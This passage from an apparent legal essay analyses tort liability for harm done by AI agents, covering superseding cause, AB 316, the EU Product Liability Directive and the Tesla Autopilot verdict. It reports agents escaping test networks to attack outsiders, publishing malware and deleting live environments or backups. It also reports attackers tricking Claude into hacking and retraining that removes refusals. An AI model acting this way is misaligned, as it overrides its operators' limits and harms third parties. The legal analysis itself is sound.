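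| Was the intervention extraordinary? | Probably not, since network mistakes are common |
| Did it operate independently of the situation that the defendant created? | Partly. The evaluator built the network, but for the developer's test |
| Was it a third person's act or omission? | Yes |
| Was it a wrong towards the victim? | Yes, if the evaluator owed the victim a duty |
| How blameworthy was it? | Careless, with no sign of intent |

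Two of these considerations clearly favour the developer, but almost any careless bystander would satisfy them. The others, especially the kind of harm, lean towards the victim. Under section 449, the question is what made it risky to run the model without safeguards. The obvious answer is that the model might reach the internet, so the open network would be the risk that made the developer's conduct careless.

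The developer would, however, have a real defence under section 448 if one of the evaluator's employees deliberately used the agent to attack a former employer's server, provided that the developer had no reason to suspect the employee. The safeguards it removed for the test might have stopped the attack, but a developer would not normally expect a tester to commit sabotage.

### The operator's misuse

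Most operator misuse is ordinary carelessness of the kind that vendors design approval prompts to catch. That carelessness may reduce the vendor's share of the damages, but it is unlikely to count as a superseding cause that relieves the vendor of liability for a dangerous default setting.

Criminal misuse is harder. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, its coding agent, against about 30 organisations. The attackers had persuaded Claude that it was doing defensive security work. After that, no leading developer could plausibly claim not to expect criminals to use agents for hacking. Developers train models to refuse such requests and monitor for abuse because they expect criminals to try. If a developer did this carelessly, section 449 would defeat an argument that the criminal's act was a superseding cause. If the developer took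 reasonable precautions and the attackers still got around them, it was not negligent and does not need the defence.

Deliberately removing a safeguard is different from exploiting its absence. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), New York's highest court considered a plastic-moulding machine with a safety gate that kept the operator's hands away from the moving parts. The factory that bought it cut a hole in the gate to suit its production process, and a 17-year-old worker put his hand through the hole and was badly injured. The court held that the manufacturer was not responsible because it had sold a safe machine and did not have to design one that customers could not modify, even if it knew that customers modified its machines.

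*Robinson* helps a developer that releases a well-protected model with downloadable weights if someone else retrains it to remove its refusals. A claimant would answer that a few hours of cheap retraining is less of an obstacle than cutting a hole in a machine, and that the developer knew how easy it was. *Robinson* would not help the developers in the Irregular tests, because they had agreed to leave the safeguards off. Whether it applies to software at all is unsettled.

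### The argument that responsibility had passed to a contractor

The developer's best argument is that containment had become the evaluator's job, and Section 452 gives that argument a legal basis. The classic illustration is an Arkansas case, *Pittsburg Reduction Co. v. Horton* (1908). A company left blasting caps on open ground near a school. A ten-year-old boy took some home and played with them for several days, and his mother saw them. He traded them to another boy, who lost a hand when one exploded. The court held that the first boy's parents broke the causal link between the company and the injury by letting him keep the caps.

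A developer could make a stronger case than the company in *Horton*, which had left explosives lying around. The developer chose a specialist that built and controlled the network, and was told, or reasonably believed, that the network was sealed. If a company could not rely on an expert in those circumstances, it would have to repeat all of the expert's work, and there would be little point in hiring one.

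The *Restatement*'s commentary directs courts to consider, among other things, how serious the danger is, what the third person knows about it, how likely the third person is to take care, and how much time has passed. An evaluator's expertise favours the developer. The danger does not, because the more harm an agent can do, the less reasonable it is to rely entirely on somebody else. Time doesn't help the developer either, because it is hard to say that responsibility has left a company that is still participating. In *Horton*, the company had no further part in events after the boy took the caps, whereas a developer in a pre-release test supplies the model and often the prompt, agrees on the safeguards, and may receive the transcripts.

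It is less clear what the evaluator knew. The evaluator knew that the models could hack, but the developer knew far more about how they behaved. Anthropic had chosen between two versions of Mythos 5 and released the one that had not been trained to accept failure. An evaluator that did not know this would have had less reason to expect the model to leave the exercise. If a developer wants responsibility to shift to its contractor, it should at least tell the contractor what it knows about the danger.

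The victim can also make a simpler reply: the evaluator's mistake was foreseeable. People who configure complicated systems under time pressure, as Irregular's engineers do, make errors. Security engineers use several layers of defence because they assume one will eventually fail. The developer removed one of those layers when it agreed to switch off its safeguards, which made safety depend more on the network. It could hardly call the network's failure an extraordinary event.

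A developer that removes its safety classifiers for a hacking test has more reason to check the network. It could argue that it had no choice, because the test cannot run with the classifiers on, but that justifies removing them only if something else contains the model.

Finally, a company remains liable for some duties even when it hires someone else to perform them. Under section 416 of the *Restatement (Second)*, if work is likely to create a peculiar risk of physical harm unless special precautions are taken, whoever hires a contractor to do it is liable if the contractor carelessly omits those precautions. Demolition beside a busy street is a typical example. Section 427A goes further for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting. If either section applied, the evaluator's carelessness could not supersede the developer's liability, because the developer would be liable for that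 carelessness too.

Running an attacking agent without safeguards fits the definition of a peculiar risk quite well, because the work is reasonably safe with a sealed network and dangerous without one. California courts have narrowed the doctrine, but mainly for claims by the contractor's injured employees, who usually have workers' compensation. In *Privette v. Superior Court* (1993), the state supreme court explained that the doctrine had developed to protect innocent bystanders and neighbours, and the victims of an escaped agent are in roughly that position. But these sections cover only physical harm, so stolen credentials and leaked chat histories probably don't qualify, though a wiped server might.

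### Whether the contractor argument is really about fault

Section 452 may matter less than it seems, because the facts that support it also bear on whether the developer was negligent. If a careful developer would have trusted Irregular to seal the network, relying on Irregular was not negligent, and the developer does not need superseding cause to win on that point. If a careful developer would have checked, it would have done so because Irregular might have made a mistake, and under section 449 the developer cannot use that mistake as an excuse.

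The defence can therefore help the developer mainly when its carelessness was unrelated to containment, or when the contractor's conduct was so bad that a careful developer would not have guarded against it. An example of the second situation is an evaluator that discovered an open gateway, saw an agent attacking a hospital, and let the test continue to finish on time. The developer may still have been careless not to check the gateway, but a court could find that the evaluator's decision superseded that carelessness as the cause. It would be a close case, because checking the gateway would have prevented the attack.

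Courts also need the defence less than they once did. Before comparative fault, a defendant who was slightly to blame could have to pay all the damages, and courts could avoid that by calling someone else's act a superseding cause. Now a jury can assign the developer a small percentage of the fault. The Connecticut Supreme Court relied on this reasoning in *Barry v. Quality Steel Products* (2003), where roofers fell after a bracket failed and the manufacturer blamed the people who had installed it. The court abandoned the defence where the later act was merely careless, but kept it for unforeseeable intentional wrongs, crimes and forces of nature.

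The US Supreme Court, by contrast, held in *Exxon v. Sofec* (1996) that superseding cause survives alongside comparative fault in maritime cases, which is useful to a developer. An Exxon tanker broke loose from its mooring off Hawaii in a storm. Its captain got it to a safe position but then failed for some time to plot the ship's location, and it ran aground. Exxon sued the companies responsible for the mooring, and the Court held that the captain's extraordinary negligence was the sole proximate cause of the loss.

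*Sofec* differs from the Irregular cases because the danger from the broken mooring had largely passed by the time the captain made his mistake. An agent running without safeguards remains dangerous for as long as the test continues. *Sofec* would fit better if an evaluator had caught an escaping agent, shut it down safely, and then carelessly started it again on an open network.

### Scholars on autonomy and foreseeability

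*Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question. Scholars have disagreed about it for decades. *Liability for Distributed Artificial Intelligences* (Karnow, 1996) argued that when many programs interacted in ways nobody could predict, ordinary ideas of causation would break down and courts would have no sensible way to choose one responsible person. Karnow proposed a registry that would certify programs and pay victims from an insurance fund, without asking who was to blame.

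A system that learns after it leaves its designers may behave in ways that depend on experiences they did not control. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016), Matthew Scherer suggested that a court might treat those experiences as a superseding cause, which could leave victims uncompensated. Weston Kowert's *The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions* (2017) addresses the related problem of how far a developer can foresee what will happen when people interact with its system.

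These concerns apply less to the agents of 2026 than they may seem to. Scherer was writing about systems that keep learning in use, but developers train today's models before release, and the weights usually stay fixed during a task. The context does change, but the developer or operator can record most of it. More importantly, *Derdiarian* requires only that the general kind of accident be foreseeable. Nobody predicted that Mythos 5 would look for a phone number to register a malicious package, but an unauthorised attack on an outsider is a fairly obvious risk of a hacking test.

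Ramakrishnan's proposal to let juries decide cases of crime-like behaviour by a model leads to almost the opposite conclusion from Scherer's. Conduct that a developer might present as an independent criminal act would count against the developer. One advantage is that the victim does not need to understand how the developer trained the model. The proposal is harder on a developer that trained its model carefully but was unlucky, though a jury could still find that it had not been negligent.

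The disagreement depends partly on why human choices matter in law. *Causation in the Law* (1959), by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, argues that a free, deliberate and informed act by another person normally breaks the chain of causation, because we treat people as the source of their own actions. If a court extended this to AI models, developers would gain protection as their models got better at deliberating. That would be perverse, since the model cannot pay and the developer would benefit from making it more autonomous. The model's capacity for choice matters much less under the *Restatement (Third)*, where the court asks only whether the harm came from a risk that made the developer's conduct careless.

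Gabriel Weil goes further in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), proposing that courts treat the training and deployment of advanced models with unpredictable capabilities as an abnormally dangerous activity, so that developers are strictly liable. This would almost remove the argument about contractors, because under section 522 of the *Restatement (Second)*, someone engaged in such an activity remains liable even if the harm resulted from another person's unexpected carelessness or recklessness. The proposal would also make developers liable for accidents that reasonable care could not have prevented. Weil accepts this because he wants developers to invest in safety beyond what a court could identify as reasonable care. Courts have so far applied the category to activities such as blasting and storing explosives, and they have been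 reluctant to expand it.

### Human choices in the chatbot suits

Developers have already made arguments about later acts in suits over chatbots, where the final act was a person's. American courts traditionally treated suicide as a superseding cause, with exceptions such as when the defendant had caused an uncontrollable impulse or had custody of someone it knew to be at risk. More recently, courts have often considered whether the suicide was foreseeable.

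In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had spent months talking to chatbots on the Character.AI app. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, allowed most of the claims to go ahead, including negligence and product liability. Her ruling was mainly about free speech and whether the app could count as a product. She assumed Garcia's allegations were true, as courts do at that stage, so she did not decide what had caused the death. Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle in January 2026. The case shows that such a claim can survive an early challenge, but it is weak authority on superseding cause.

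The defence comes up more directly in *Raine v. OpenAI*. Matthew and Maria Raine sued in San Francisco in August 2025. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had killed himself after discussing suicide with ChatGPT for months. In its answer that November, OpenAI denied causing his death and argued that misuse or unforeseeable use of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to the harm. It said Adam had evaded its safety measures and broken its terms of use, and that ChatGPT had told him more than 100 times to seek help.

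The Raines allege that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm. If that is right, it is hard to call his suicide unforeseeable, and section 449 would apply much as it does to an escaped agent. A company that builds a system to detect suicidal users has identified suicide as a hazard. OpenAI has a more promising argument about but-for causation, because it says he had been suicidal for years before he used ChatGPT. A jury could believe that without finding that his suicide was a superseding cause.

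A developer has a stronger superseding-cause defense when a user commits a crime against someone else. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a woman's claim that ChatGPT encouraged the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI says that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. Whether it could have known would matter under section 448, because a murder supersedes earlier negligence unless the defendant should have foreseen it. British Columbia has tried to answer that defense in its own suit over the Tumbler Ridge school shooting by alleging that OpenAI could have prevented the attack if it had warned the police about the shooter's use of ChatGPT.

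Superseding cause is a weaker defence for the developer when an agent breaks into a server. ChatGPT's words can injure someone only if a person decides to act on them, and that person is usually an adult whom the law holds responsible. With an agent, there may be no human decision between its command and the damage to the server. A developer that loses on superseding cause in a chatbot case would have little reason to expect the defence to work for an agent, and one that wins could not infer much about whether it would.

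## Two statutes that limit blame-shifting: California's AB 316 and the EU Product Liability Directive

Under the common law, a developer's defense that its model made the decision would probably fail, but a victim might spend years in court establishing that. California's AB 316 now rules out this defense by statute. The EU's new Product Liability Directive goes further, because it also stops a manufacturer from paying a victim less by blaming someone else's mistake. But it protects far fewer victims, and most of the companies that agents attacked in 2026 would receive no compensation under it.

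### What AB 316 takes away

AB 316 took effect on January 1, 2026 and added section 1714.46 to the California Civil Code. Under this section, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm".

Those verbs cover nearly everyone involved in an agent incident. In the dental supplier's case, the developer trained the model and the evaluator used it, so neither could shift the blame to the model. The same goes for a company that builds a harness around another firm's model and for a customer whose coding agent wipes a stranger's data.

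The legislature was mostly acting pre-emptively. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis written for the committee's hearing, found one defendant that had tried this defence, Air Canada, and none that had succeeded with it. The airline's chatbot had told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after flying to his grandmother's funeral. Air Canada refused to pay and argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and awarded Moffatt 812.02 Canadian dollars in damages and fees.

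Assemblywoman Maggy Krell called AB 316 a "simple but powerful guardrail" in her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025). The law firm Baker Botts calls it "narrow but targeted", which seems more accurate, since its main practical benefit is to save victims the cost of arguing the point.

AB 316 probably also prevents jurors from assigning a share of fault to the model itself. Defendants may still offer evidence about the fault of "any other person or entity", but the Code defines artificial intelligence as a "system", which cannot breach a duty because it cannot owe one. If jurors believed that the model's recklessness accounted for 40 percent of the harm, they would have to divide that 40 percent among the people and companies behind the model, for example by blaming the developer for its training and the evaluator for failing to monitor it.

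### What AB 316 leaves

The statute expressly preserves every other affirmative defence, "including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", and evidence of other people's comparative fault. A developer can therefore still blame an evaluator's open gateway or an operator's careless permissions, and argue that either was a superseding cause.

The legislature added that part in September 2025. TechNet, a network of technology executives, and the California Chamber of Commerce had warned that courts might read the original bill as excluding any evidence about an AI system. TechNet also objected that the bill could impose strict liability, meaning liability without fault. The final text largely resolves that objection because a plaintiff must still prove every element of the claim, including carelessness in a negligence claim.

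The statute is harder to apply when a developer argues that nobody could have predicted what its model did. This argument could be evidence about foreseeability, which the statute allows, or a restatement of the autonomy defence, which it forbids. The California Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), the analysis prepared for the final vote, supports both readings. It describes the claim that an AI "acted unforeseeably" as one the bill seeks to foreclose, but it also lists the amendment that preserves evidence of foreseeability.

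Courts start with a statute's words, so they will probably admit evidence about what the developer knew or could have found out. For example, a developer could show it took care by testifying that it ran the model a thousand times and the model never left its network. A judge should exclude the defence that the model decided to leave, because that is a claim about the model rather than the developer's care. But a lawyer can make that argument while appearing to offer evidence of care.

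A defendant can also still use the model's disposition as evidence against another company. Irregular could not defend itself in California by saying that Claude chose to attack, but it could offer Anthropic's replay experiments to show that Anthropic had supplied an unusually reckless model without a warning. AB 316 may therefore lead to more disputes between developers and evaluators, since neither can defend itself by saying that the model acted on its own.

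That argument need not reduce the victim's compensation much. Since voters passed Proposition 51 in 1986, a California defendant has paid only its own share of non-economic damages, such as compensation for pain, but defendants remain jointly liable for economic damages, such as repair bills. The Assembly's analysis is therefore too broad when it states, in its example of a pedestrian injured by a careless software company's navigation system, that the pedestrian's recovery would fall in proportion to other parties' fault. When an agent wipes a server, nearly all the damages are economic, so blaming the evaluator would mostly affect what the two companies owe each other.

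Searches in early December 2026 found no ruling that applies section 1714.46. The Hugging Face suits in San Francisco could produce one, but they fit the statute imperfectly because it refers to harm "to the plaintiff" and neither LASST nor the state owned the hacked servers. In its complaint, the California Attorney General dismisses "science fiction fantasies of 'rogue' AI systems" and traces the attack to OpenAI's decision to test dangerous models in a flawed environment. AB 316 encourages cases like this, which are based on decisions made by people at the company.

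Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) notes that AB 316 does not change federal criminal law. Courts may not need the statute in computer-access cases. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, which the paper describes, Amazon objected to an AI browser that logged in to Amazon customers' accounts with their consent. The court granted a preliminary injunction, focusing on Amazon's claim that the access had continued after Amazon revoked permission. It did not ask whether a human had directed each login. The injunction is on hold while Perplexity appeals.

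### Software as a product in the EU

EU member states must apply the *Directive on liability for defective products* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2024) to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, which did not mention software, so lawyers disagreed about whether it covered software. The new directive lists software as a product. According to its recitals (the numbered explanations before the binding articles), this holds whether the software runs on the customer's device or in the cloud, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity is exempt.

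A claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Under one recital, which directly addresses the scapegoat problem, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". Recitals guide courts but don't bind them, so this is weaker than AB 316, though it leads to much the same result.

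Proving a defect in a model could require the kind of replay experiments that only its developer can run. The Directive reduces this problem in two ways. If a claimant presents a plausible case, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link in certain situations, unless the defendant rebuts the presumption:

| Situation | What the court presumes |
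|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose evidence as required | Defect |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | Defect |
| An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage | Defect |
| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | Causal link |
| Proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, and a defect or a link is likely | Defect, causal link or both |

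The last row matters most for AI. National courts in Europe often demand a high degree of probability, but under this rule a claimant needs to show only that the defect or the causal link is likely. The recitals cite machine learning as a reason proof may be too difficult, and state that the claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works.

Developers keep some good arguments. The release of a better product does not by itself make the older one defective, so the improved behaviour of Mythos 5.1 would not be enough to prove Mythos 5 defective. A manufacturer also escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced knowledge available, so "nobody could have predicted it" can still be a defence in European law. The period that counts includes the time during which the manufacturer still controls the product, and a developer that hosts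 its own model can usually update it at any time. After the incidents of 2026, a developer would struggle to prove that nobody could have discovered a tendency to attack outsiders. Member states may remove this defence for particular types of product.

### Who pays the victim under the Directive

Under the Directive, businesses liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable. If a coding tool contains another company's model and a defect in the model makes the tool defective, both companies are liable as manufacturers, one of the whole product and the other of a component. Whichever pays can seek recourse from the other under national law. An exception lets small software firms agree in advance that the company integrating their component will not pursue them.

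The model's developer can still shift some blame here. It is not liable if it proves that the fault lies in the tool's design or in instructions the toolmaker gave it. A developer could use this defence if a toolmaker had removed every approval prompt, though it would still have to show that the model was not the defective part.

The Directive differs most from California's law in its treatment of third parties. Under Article 13, a third party's act or omission does not reduce the manufacturer's liability, even if it contributed to the damage. The recitals give the example of a hacker who exploits a weakness in a product. An operator that sets careless permissions is normally a third party too, because the Directive imposes liability on those who make, supply or substantially modify products, but not on those who merely use them. The developer would have to pay the victim in full and then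 try to recover money from the operator under national law.

A developer can still deny that its product was defective and argue that the operator's configuration caused all the damage. But if it admits the defect, it can't use the operator's contribution to reduce its own liability.

Under the Directive, a court may reduce or refuse compensation if the victim negligently contributed to the damage, for example by not installing an update that would have prevented it. Contract terms cannot limit what the manufacturer owes the victim, so a clause saying that you use an agent "entirely at your own risk" would have no effect on a claim under the Directive.

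### An unreleased model in a contractor's test

The dental supplier's case shows how much depends on the type of victim. Suppose the model was unreleased, the supplier is a company in Sacramento, and California law applies. The supplier sues the developer and the evaluator for negligence. AB 316 prevents both from blaming the model, but the developer can still blame the evaluator's open gateway. Even if the jury again assigns the developer only 20 percent of the fault, the supplier can collect its whole $180,000 from the developer, because repair costs are an economic loss.

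The supplier might never get that far, because it first has to prove that the developer was careless and get past the rule on financial loss. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the state supreme court refused to compensate businesses that lost income when a gas leak drove residents out of the area but damaged none of the businesses' property. The supplier can argue that its loss did come from damage to something it owned, because the agent wiped its database. That argument works only if the court treats stored data as property.

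If the supplier is a company in Dublin, the Directive gives it no claim, because only natural persons (human beings) can claim compensation. A sole trader would do little better, because the Directive excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes, and its recitals exclude data used for work even if the owner also used it privately.

The developer could also argue that it had not put the model on the market, but the Directive also covers products "put into service", meaning first used commercially in the Union without having been on the market before. Its definition of a manufacturer includes a company that makes a product for its own use. A paid evaluation run in Berlin might therefore count as putting the model into service. A test run in Tel Aviv or California probably would not, although a claimant could argue that an agent working on a server in Dublin is in use there.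 The identity of the victim is therefore a stronger defence for the developer.

People whose information was on the company's server would also have trouble claiming compensation. The Directive covers the destruction or corruption of private data but leaves leaks to data protection law, and most of the damage in the Irregular incidents consisted of agents copying data and credentials. The person whose account Opus 4.7 deleted would come closest to having a claim, if the account was private and losing it cost them money.

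The Dublin supplier can still sue for negligence under Irish law, which the Directive leaves in place. The AI Liability Directive, a companion measure that the European Commission proposed in 2022 for fault-based claims, would have made that easier for businesses as well as consumers. It would have let courts presume, in some circumstances, that a defendant's breach of a relevant duty of care caused the AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. Companies damaged by someone else's agent lost the most from that decision, since the Product Liability Directive gives them no claim.

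### A released agent that deletes a consumer's photographs

The result changes if the victim is a consumer and the agent is on the market. Suppose an American developer releases an agent in February 2027, and a retired teacher in Lisbon asks it to free up space on her laptop. The agent deletes fifteen years of family photographs and then empties her online backup. A recovery firm charges her €1,200 to get most of them back.

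The agent is now a product on the EU market, and the photographs are private data. She can argue that the deletion was an obvious malfunction, which would create a presumption of defect. The developer might reply that she had asked the agent to delete files. She could then rely on the presumption of defect for cases where proof is excessively difficult. Once she establishes a defect, such as a tendency to delete files without checking, the court would presume that it caused the loss, because lost files are typical of that defect.

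If the storage company had let the agent erase the backup instantly, as Railway's systems did in the PocketOS case, the developer would still owe her the full amount. If she had approved a list of files without reading it, a court might reduce her compensation. The developer's terms of use would not affect her claim. She might also be able to sue a European importer, because the Directive makes importers liable when the manufacturer is based outside the Union.

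Her compensation could still be small. The recovery fee counts as a material loss, but compensation for distress over the missing photographs depends on national law. If the backup had survived and she could have restored everything for free, she would ordinarily have no material loss.

In California, AB 316 would stop a defendant from defending itself by arguing that the agent acted autonomously, but it would do little else for a similar customer. She would still need to prove that the defendant was careless or persuade the court that the agent was a defective product, and she might have accepted terms that limited her claim.

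### Late transposition and proposals in Congress

A directive takes effect through national laws, which member states must pass by 9 December 2026, according to Solicitors Journal. Searches in early December found no official count of the states that had done so. Delays would not be unusual. In September 2026, the Commission sent formal notices to 18 countries that had not reported that they had fully adopted some electricity market rules into national law, according to The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* (2026).

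If Portugal missed the deadline for writing the Directive into national law, the teacher in Lisbon could not rely on the Directive itself against a private company. Portuguese courts would have to interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as they could, and she might have a claim against the state for the delay.

The closest US federal counterpart is the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products and create a federal claim against developers for defective design, inadequate warnings and similar failings. A company that deploys a system could also be liable, for instance if it substantially modified the system. The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee. It will lapse if it has not become law when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

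Other federal proposals would restrict state law through pre-emption, the rule that valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. The California Attorney General campaigned against one such proposal, a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill in July 2025. That December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and asking officials to draft a national standard for Congress. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so AB 316 remains in force unless Congress overrides it or a court blocks it.

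The effect of any pre-emption law would depend heavily on its wording. If Congress overrode only state laws written specifically for AI, California victims would lose AB 316 but could still sue for ordinary negligence, so the loss would be modest. If it also blocked negligence claims over how companies train and test their models, the Sacramento supplier would lose its main claim against the developer.

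## The Tesla Autopilot verdict and ways of setting shares

AB 316 stops a defendant from blaming the model, but a jury must still decide what percentage of the fault belongs to each company and person. No jury appears to have done this yet for damage caused by an AI agent. The clearest precedent is *Benavides v. Tesla*. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami divided the fault for a fatal crash between the driver and Tesla, which had made the car and its driver-assistance system.

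### The crash and Tesla's defence

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S near Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged. Autopilot can steer, brake and accelerate on its own, but the driver has to keep watching the road. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. His car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour, according to Insurance Journal (2026), and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing next to the Tahoe. The crash killed her and severely injured him. McGee admitted to police that he had looked down and run the stop sign, as Michigan Public's *A lawsuit against Tesla and its driver-assistance technology goes to trial* (2025) reports.

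Angulo and Benavides's family settled with McGee and sued Tesla for defective design and inadequate warnings. They argued that Tesla should have blocked Autopilot on roads it was not suited to, used a camera to check that drivers were watching the road, and made the car brake for the Tahoe.

Tesla replied that McGee alone caused the crash, which it said "had nothing to do with Tesla's Autopilot technology" (Fortune, 2025). In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and that his hands were on the wheel for the last 20 seconds. According to the motion, he drove that road every week and knew that the car stopped at the sign only when he braked. The motion also said that the car gave him an audible alert and four visual warnings in the last 75 seconds, and that he admitted he would not have crashed if he had been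 paying attention.

That admission makes McGee's inattention a but-for cause of the crash, but Tesla's design was also a but-for cause if a safer design would have prevented it. Tesla argues that no car sold in 2019 would have stopped in those conditions. That is a good answer to the complaint about braking, but a weaker one to the complaints that Autopilot's design let McGee stop watching the road. Tesla also says that neither a camera nor a road restriction would have changed the behaviour of such a reckless driver, and that the plaintiffs' experts were speculating when they said otherwise.

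But Tesla also acknowledges in the motion that any safety feature "may embolden a few reckless drivers". If Autopilot emboldened McGee, it helped cause the crash, and Tesla must instead argue that the design was reasonable because it made other drivers safer.

Before the trial, the court had largely rejected the theory that only the driver was to blame, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. The jury assigned 67 percent of the responsibility to the driver, McGee, and 33 percent to Tesla.

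### How 33 percent became $243 million

The jury valued the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million, more than they had asked for. Florida generally makes each wrongdoer pay only its own share, so Tesla owed 33 percent of that.

| | Full loss | Tesla's share |
|---|---|---|
| Angulo | $70 million | $23.10 million |
| Benavides's family | $59 million | $19.47 million |
| Total compensation | $129 million | $42.57 million |
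| Punitive damages | | $200 million |
| Total judgment | | $242.57 million |

McGee's share came to $86.43 million. Few drivers have that much money or insurance, and the plaintiffs cannot collect more from him than he agreed to pay in the settlement, so most of his share will probably go unpaid. Under joint and several liability, the plaintiffs could have claimed the full $129 million from Tesla, less a credit for the settlement.

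Punitive damages punish a defendant for its own conduct, so the jury imposed the $200 million on Tesla alone. Tesla's 33 percent share of fault could still reduce that sum, because Florida normally caps punitive damages at three times compensatory damages. A cap based on the full $129 million would be $387 million, leaving the award intact, while a cap based on Tesla's $42.57 million share would be about $127.7 million, reducing the award by $72.3 million. Tesla argues that using the full amount would punish it for McGee's conduct, and that the US Constitution limits the award further, to no more than $42.57 million.

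Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) goes further and argues that a punitive award has no legal basis when the jury found the driver primarily responsible. This is mistaken because the jury's percentages compare Tesla's conduct with McGee's, while punitive damages depend on how bad Tesla's conduct was in itself. A company could behave outrageously and still deserve a smaller share than an even worse driver. Tesla has a stronger argument in *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), where a Florida appeal court refused to allow punitive damages over another Autopilot crash, on evidence Tesla says was materially identical.

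In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement offer before the trial, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*. Its appeal is now before the Eleventh Circuit. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* supports Tesla on behalf of several business groups. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also support Tesla. Electrek reports that they want the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times Tesla's share. A news search covering September 2026 onwards found no ruling.

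One verdict is weak evidence of how other cases will end. Tesla won the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, in which the driver had been drinking. In September 2026, it settled a suit over a Model S that had hit a parked fire truck in California (Lambert (2026), *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*). Benavides was also unusual because the victims were bystanders. Most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the drivers, and in most states a driver who was 67 percent at fault would recover nothing (Marquette University Law School (2025), *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*).

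### Where an agent differs from driver assistance

The 67/33 split should not become a starting point for cases about agents. McGee was in the driver's seat and had a legal duty to watch the road at all times, whereas people use agents so that they don't have to watch each step. An operator who leaves an agent alone for an hour may be careless, depending on what the agent can access, but is usually less careless than a driver who looks away from the road at 62 miles per hour.

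AI agents also contribute to harm differently than Autopilot did. The complaint against Autopilot was mainly that it failed to restrain a driver who was pressing the accelerator, whereas nobody told Kiro to delete a live environment or Mythos 5 to publish malware. Because an agent chooses how to pursue its goal, its developer would often deserve a larger share of the blame than Tesla received.

The plaintiffs' argument about inattention does apply to AI agents. Users learn to stop checking a system that works well nearly all the time, and they may also stop checking a coding tool that asks for approval fifty times a day. Marketing matters too. In the fire truck case, the judge found the name "Autopilot" "plausibly misleading". A vendor that advertises an agent as able to work on its own will have trouble arguing later that the customer should have supervised it constantly.

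### How courts choose the percentages

The American Law Institute covers this subject in a separate volume, the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Apportionment of Liability* (2000). Section 8 lists two factors for setting shares. The first is the nature of each person's risky conduct, including whether they knew about the risk, were indifferent to it or intended the harm. The second is the strength of the causal connection between that conduct and the harm. The commentary on the second factor mentions how remote the connection was, when each person acted, and how closely the harm matched the risk they had created.

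Section 8 doesn't specify how much weight each factor should get. Jurors write percentages that add up to 100 on a form and normally give no reasons. We therefore don't know whether the Miami jurors assigned Tesla 33 percent because they thought it had been less careless than McGee or because its design seemed less directly connected to the crash.

In the dental supplier's case, the imaginary jury assigned 70 percent to the evaluator, 20 percent to the developer and 10 percent to the supplier. Section 8 could support those figures if the evaluator knew it was running an attacking agent and didn't check the gateway, while the developer had no particular reason for concern. Suppose emails then showed that the developer's staff had discussed the model's tendency to ignore warning signs and decided not to tell the evaluator. The events of that night would be the same, but the developer's awareness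 of the risk could justify doubling its share.

English judges usually set the percentages themselves and give reasons, which makes the uncertainty easier to see. They consider blameworthiness and "causative potency", much like the approach in section 8. In *Jackson v Murray* (2015), a Scottish case that reached the UK Supreme Court, a 13-year-old girl stepped out from behind her school minibus into the path of a car that was going too fast. On essentially the same facts, the trial judge held her 90 percent responsible, the appeal court 70 percent and the Supreme Court 50 percent, by three votes to two. Lord Reed called apportionment a "rough and ready exercise".

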